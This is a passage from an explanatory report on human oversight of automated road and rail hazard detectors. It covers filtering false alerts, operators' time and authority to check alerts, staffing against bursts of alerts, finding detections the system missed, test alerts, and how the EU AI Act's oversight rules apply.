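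In the place-matching test, checks by the two strongest models raised the share of accepted matches that were correct from 75% to 91%, and rejected only about 1% of the correct matches. Waheed and colleagues report that conventional checks had also accepted 99% of the false matches that vision-language models accepted. This is weak evidence of shared errors, because several of the conventional checks accepted nearly every false match at one of the thresholds tested, which made a large overlap almost inevitable.

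The filter should share fewer of the detector's errors if it has information the detector lacks, such as a second camera's view, a thermal image, an earlier image of the same place or the train timetable.

An owner should therefore test a filter on the detector's own stored alerts. The filter can then run in the background at first, while operators still receive every alert and staff record which of the rejected ones were real. On the invented network, it would reject about 7,800 alerts in 30 days. Reviewing them all at ten seconds each would take about 22 hours and should reveal 13 or 14 real hazards. A 10% sample of the rejected alerts would probably contain one or two, too few to tell whether the filter was discarding 5% of true alerts or 15%.

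## Making the operator's check count

A human check improves on the detector only if the operator treats true alerts differently from false ones. On the invented road network, an operator who confirmed all 297 daily alerts would order 297 responses for nine incidents, the same number as an automatic system, but with a delay. An operator who accepted 98% of the true alerts and rejected 95% of the false ones would order about 23 responses and still reach nearly all nine incidents. Neither operator would find the tenth incident, because the detector sent no alert for it.

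### What a check needs

The operator needs enough time to look, decide and act before the hazard hurts someone. An owner can calculate how long the check can take by working backwards from the moment of collision. If a train will reach a crossing in 60 seconds, and it takes 15 seconds to radio the driver and 25 seconds to stop the train, the operator has 20 seconds for the check. At Yokohama, the train driver had less than two seconds, so no check was possible.

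The operator also needs evidence other than the alert. A live view from a second camera is better than the still picture that triggered the detector, because a reflection that caused a false alert may also fool a person looking at the same picture. A replay of the seconds before the alert would help on roads, where many vehicles drive off before anyone looks.

Operators' authority to act matters as much as the evidence they have. The Washington Metro's controllers could not change the speed commands that the signalling sent to trains. Operators should be able to close a lane or stop a train without asking permission, and managers should not criticise them for a reasonable stop that turns out to be needless. Otherwise, operators have a reason to reject doubtful alerts.

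Operators can judge doubtful alerts better if they know the detector's record. A display might show that 12 of the last 40 night-time alerts from this camera were true, and that the detector often misses motorcycles. Operators also need to learn how their decisions turned out. Someone who dismisses an alert at 3 a.m. may never hear that a patrol found a car there at 3:20. A short list of such cases at the next shift would let operators correct mistakes they could not otherwise discover.

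An operator without these things can do little more than confirm what the detector reports. One way to test for this is to establish afterwards which alerts were true, then compare how often operators accepted the true and the false ones. If they accepted 90% of both, they weren't telling them apart, and the check only added delay. This is a better test than overall agreement with the detector, which can be high simply because most of the alerts were correct.

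### Staffing for the busiest ten minutes

At 90 seconds each, 297 alerts a day take about 7.4 hours of work. One person on duty at all times can manage that, but covering all 168 hours of the week requires about five full-time employees, each working perhaps 35 hours.

Waiting times grow much faster than the number of alerts. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that alerts arrive at random, every check takes 90 seconds and the operator has no other duties.

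| Alerts per day | Share of time spent checking | Average wait before a check starts |
|---|---|---|
| 297 | 31% | 20 seconds |
| 594 | 62% | 73 seconds |
| 891 | 93% | Nearly 10 minutes |

In the last row, the operator has enough hours in the day to check every alert, but almost ten minutes pass before the operator first looks at a stopped car. A manager who planned staffing from the daily total would miss this delay.

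Alerts are harder to check when they arrive in bursts. If 200 arrive within ten minutes, one person needs five hours to check them all, and an alert waits about 2.4 hours on average. Keeping up with the burst would take 30 operators. No road authority will keep 30 people on standby for a ten-minute burst, so authorities have to reduce the number of alerts before they reach the control room. If software grouped the 200 alerts into 20, three operators could keep up.

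Snow, holiday traffic and the evening rush predictably bring more breakdowns, so managers can schedule a second operator for those times. For unexpected peaks, they can train colleagues at other desks to help when the queue reaches a set length. When the Salem alert arrived, the analyst at Norfolk Southern had urgent alerts on three other trains and nobody to pass it to.

### Alerts nobody has reviewed

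An alert that nobody has reviewed may be true, so the system should not close it as if someone had rejected it. If nobody responds by a set deadline, the system should send the alert to a second named person. If that person does not respond either, the system can take a mild protective step that the owner has chosen in advance, such as displaying a warning sign or lowering the speed limit. The deadline should depend on how urgent the hazard is.

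If the hazard seems to have gone before anyone looks, the record should show that the alert expired without review. Someone can then check these recordings the next day, or a random sample if there are too many to check them all.

The share of alerts that operators review limits how many incidents get a response. Suppose a detector finds 90% of incidents and operators review 60% of its alerts, as the Willesden Green supervisors did. If they correctly judge 98% of the true alerts they review, only 53% of incidents get a response.

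### Finding what the detector missed

Operators who see only alerts cannot tell how many hazards the detector misses. Someone has to review video that triggered no alert, and this takes planning because misses are so rare. The hypothetical network's 100 cameras record 2,400 hours of video a day, which contain one missed incident on average. Watching one day's video at normal speed would take one reviewer more than a year of full-time work.

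Still pictures are quicker to review. One picture per camera every ten minutes makes 14,400 a day, which would take a reviewer eight hours at two seconds each. A car that stood for ten minutes would appear in at least one picture, but a two-minute stop would have only a one-in-five chance of being caught. Reviewing a random tenth of the pictures would take 48 minutes a day and, about once every ten days, would reveal a long stop that the detector had missed. Reviewers should also check extra pictures from dark or wet nights and pictures that scored just below the threshold. They should count these separately from the random sample, because misses are probably more common among them than across the whole network.

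Reviewers also miss hazards, especially when almost every picture is empty. Mixing in pictures with known hazards shows how many they find. Reviewers should not know which pictures triggered an alert, or they may look harder at those.

Independent reports take less work to use. Suppose drivers and patrols report 100 incidents in a month without prompting from the detector, and the detector found 90 of them. Its estimated detection rate is then 90%. If it found 270 real incidents altogether, the estimated total is 270 ÷ 0.9, or 300. The reports include 10 of the 30 incidents it missed, so about 20 were neither detected nor reported.

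This method, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that the detector and the reporters find incidents independently. But both tend to notice a lorry blocking two lanes and miss a motorcycle on a dark verge, which makes the estimated detection rate too high. Reports from patrols that an operator sent in response to an alert aren't independent either, so the calculation has to exclude them. Even with good data, a result of 90 out of 100 is consistent with a true rate from about 83% to 94%.

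Staged events test the whole chain, from the sensor to the response. They can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for, such as the failed processor at Willesden Green.

### Do inserted tests keep operators attentive?

An owner can test operators by inserting recorded or artificial hazards among their real alerts, without staging anything. Airports do this with X-ray software that adds pictures of weapons and explosives to images of passengers' bags. The screener finds out immediately afterwards that the threat was not real.

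The best laboratory evidence for such tests comes from Wolfe and colleagues, whose volunteers had missed far more targets in luggage pictures when targets were rare. In experiments published in 2007, several attempts to fix this failed, but short practice periods worked. During practice, targets were common and volunteers learned after each picture whether they had been right. They continued to do better after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

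The practice combined frequent targets with full feedback, so its success does not show that an occasional test without feedback would help. Wolfe and colleagues also traced the extra misses to people requiring more evidence before reporting a target, not to a weaker ability to see it. Practice that makes people more willing to report a target should therefore also increase false reports. The volunteers were also searching one picture after another, which is quite different from waiting through a night shift for an alert.

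Inserted tests cannot make up for a detector whose alerts are mostly false. On the invented network, 3% of alerts are true. Raising the share that deserve a response to 30% would take 114 test alerts a day, which would add almost three hours of checking. An owner would do better to reduce the 288 false alerts.

Tests can also do harm. An operator busy with a test may respond late to a real hazard, and one who has seen many tests may mistake a real person on the track for another test. The software should therefore withdraw a test when a real alert arrives, and otherwise tell the operator it was a test as soon as they have decided, before anyone closes a lane or stops a train. Staff may also see tests as an attempt to catch them out. At Willesden Green, secret tests would have broken the spirit of the agreement not to use the dashboard to judge performance.

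A few tests are still worthwhile as a measurement, particularly if operators know about the programme and receive the results. But if an operator passes all 20 tests in a month, the true response rate could still be as low as 86%.

### Approval first, or action first and reversal later

The system can wait for an operator to approve a response, or act at once and let the operator reverse it. If nobody answers, the first design leaves a real hazard unprotected, while the second keeps a road closed or a train stopped after a false alarm.

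The rule for setting an alert threshold, which weighs the harm from misses against the harm from false alerts, also applies to deciding whether the system should wait for the operator's approval before acting. In this case, it weighs the harm caused by waiting when the hazard is real against the harm a needless action causes until somebody reverses it.

The invented network has 32 false alerts for every true one, so acting before the operator checks is worthwhile only if the delay would do more than 32 times as much harm as a needless action. Suppose a needless lane closure costs £50 if an operator reverses it within 90 seconds. Closing lanes automatically would then cost £14,400 a day, or £1,600 for each of the nine incidents, so it would be justified only if a 90-second delay did at least £1,600 of harm per incident. A warning message that costs £1 each time would need to prevent only £32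 of harm per incident.

It is therefore safer for a system to act before an operator approves when the hazard develops faster than a person can check it, when the action is mild, or when most alerts are true. Automatic braking at Yokohama met the first condition and probably the third. Waiting for approval is safer when there is time for a proper check and the action can hurt people, as emergency braking can hurt standing passengers. Many systems can combine the two approaches, as England's motorway radar does.

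Reversing a stop or closure needs as much care as approving one. An operator who wrongly reopens a lane or clears a train to move removes the protection against a real hazard, as the signaller at Redcar did by authorising a train to pass a red signal. It makes sense to let one person stop traffic on weak evidence but to require a clear view of the site before anyone restarts it. Reversing closures also takes staff time. If 200 false alerts closed 200 sections of road within ten minutes, a lone operator would still be reopening them hours later.

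### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

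The Act sets no minimum time for a check and no maximum number of alerts per operator, so an owner still has to work out how many operators are needed. It also requires a safe way to stop the system. For a hazard detector, this takes more than a stop button, because switching it off leaves the road or track unwatched, and patrols or lower speeds have to take its place.

A general on-screen warning may not reduce automation bias. In the experiment by Peters and Scharlau, a general instruction to be sceptical did not improve people's decisions about AI advice. Showing operators examples of hazards that their detector has missed would give them something more definite to look for.

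None of these oversight duties applied yet in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them without changing Articles 14 and 26.

| System | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk road traffic system new to the market | From 2 December 2027 |
| Same type of system, already on the market before that date | Only after a significant change in design |
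| Existing high-risk system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| AI safety component of a train or other regulated rail product | High-risk classification from 2 August 2028; oversight duties to come through rail law |

Many road authorities are public bodies, so 2030 may be the relevant date for their existing detectors. Providers also have few official technical standards to work from. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

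Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whether or not a system is high-risk. The amended Act does not require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### Does a road detector count as high-risk?

According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a road traffic system is high-risk only if it is a safety component and its user is a road authority or traffic-system operator that a member state has formally identified as critical. The same detector could therefore be high-risk on one country's motorways but not another's.

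It is less clear whether a detector that only alerts an operator is a safety component. The draft includes systems that adjust traffic lights or recognise heavy objects on weak bridges, but excludes those that are merely "supportive" or "informational". In a separate list of examples, the European Commission also excludes a system that warns power-grid operators of likely outages, because the operators decide what to do and a wrong warning does not itself cause an outage.

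A stopped-vehicle detector is closer to the bridge example than to the power-grid system, although a road authority could argue the opposite. If the bridge system fails to detect a heavy load, people may be on the bridge when it collapses, just as a driver may hit a stopped car that the radar missed. The amended Act also defines a safety function as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which describes a stopped-vehicle detector well. Under the draft, however, it matters whether the system protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and a car in a live lane does not threaten the road itself.

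A detector that closes lanes or changes speed limits by itself would more clearly be a safety component. If alert-only detectors turn out to be exempt, the oversight duty will not cover the systems that depend most on an operator's check. Even the final guidelines will not fully settle the matter. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

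### How the Act applies to railways

Rail systems come under the Act through product law, because the Act's list of critical infrastructure includes road traffic but not rail. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats onboard train AI that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions and derailments as a safety component. Such a component is high-risk if the product it belongs to must undergo an independent assessment. The draft counts both false alerts and missed hazards as possible malfunctions.

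Article 14, on human oversight, does not apply directly even to high-risk rail systems. The amended Act leaves the detailed requirements to the EU's rail laws, which are to include equivalents of Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". The amendment sets a deadline of 2 August 2028 for similar changes to the law on machinery, but the passage on rail and the other sectors in its group contains no date.

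A separate camera system that alerts station staff to a fall may be in neither category, because it is not part of road traffic and may not be a component of any rail product that needs an independent assessment. The Act also does not apply to public authorities' detectors in England, the United States or Japan, where most of the field cases took place.

### Guidance from rail and road regulators

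In the United States, the Federal Railroad Administration's 2024 advisory on hot-bearing detectors is more specific about staff than the AI Act, though it is not binding. It recommends that everyone who monitors a detector desk understand railcar condition and what the detectors can do, and be able to review trends and discuss unsafe conditions with train crews. It also encourages railways to keep people qualified to examine a suspect bearing available at all hours across the network. An analyst's decision to stop a train is much less useful if nobody at the trackside can tell whether the bearing is failing.

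The agency also recommends that railways use data from near misses when they review their alert limits. These cases can reveal weaknesses before an accident happens, if someone traces them back to the detector readings. The agency's inspectors had found that railways handled detector data inconsistently. After another Norfolk Southern derailment, at New Castle, Pennsylvania, in May 2023, the inspectors examined when the alerts had reached the locomotive, the detector desk and the dispatch centre. Any railway could compare these times after a routine alert to find where delays occur.

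For England's motorways, National Highways sets targets for how quickly operators start investigating an alert and how quickly they classify it, but the published targets do not cover how often the classification is right. An operator could meet both speed targets by glancing at the picture and choosing the most common answer, so the targets need to be paired with regular accuracy checks.
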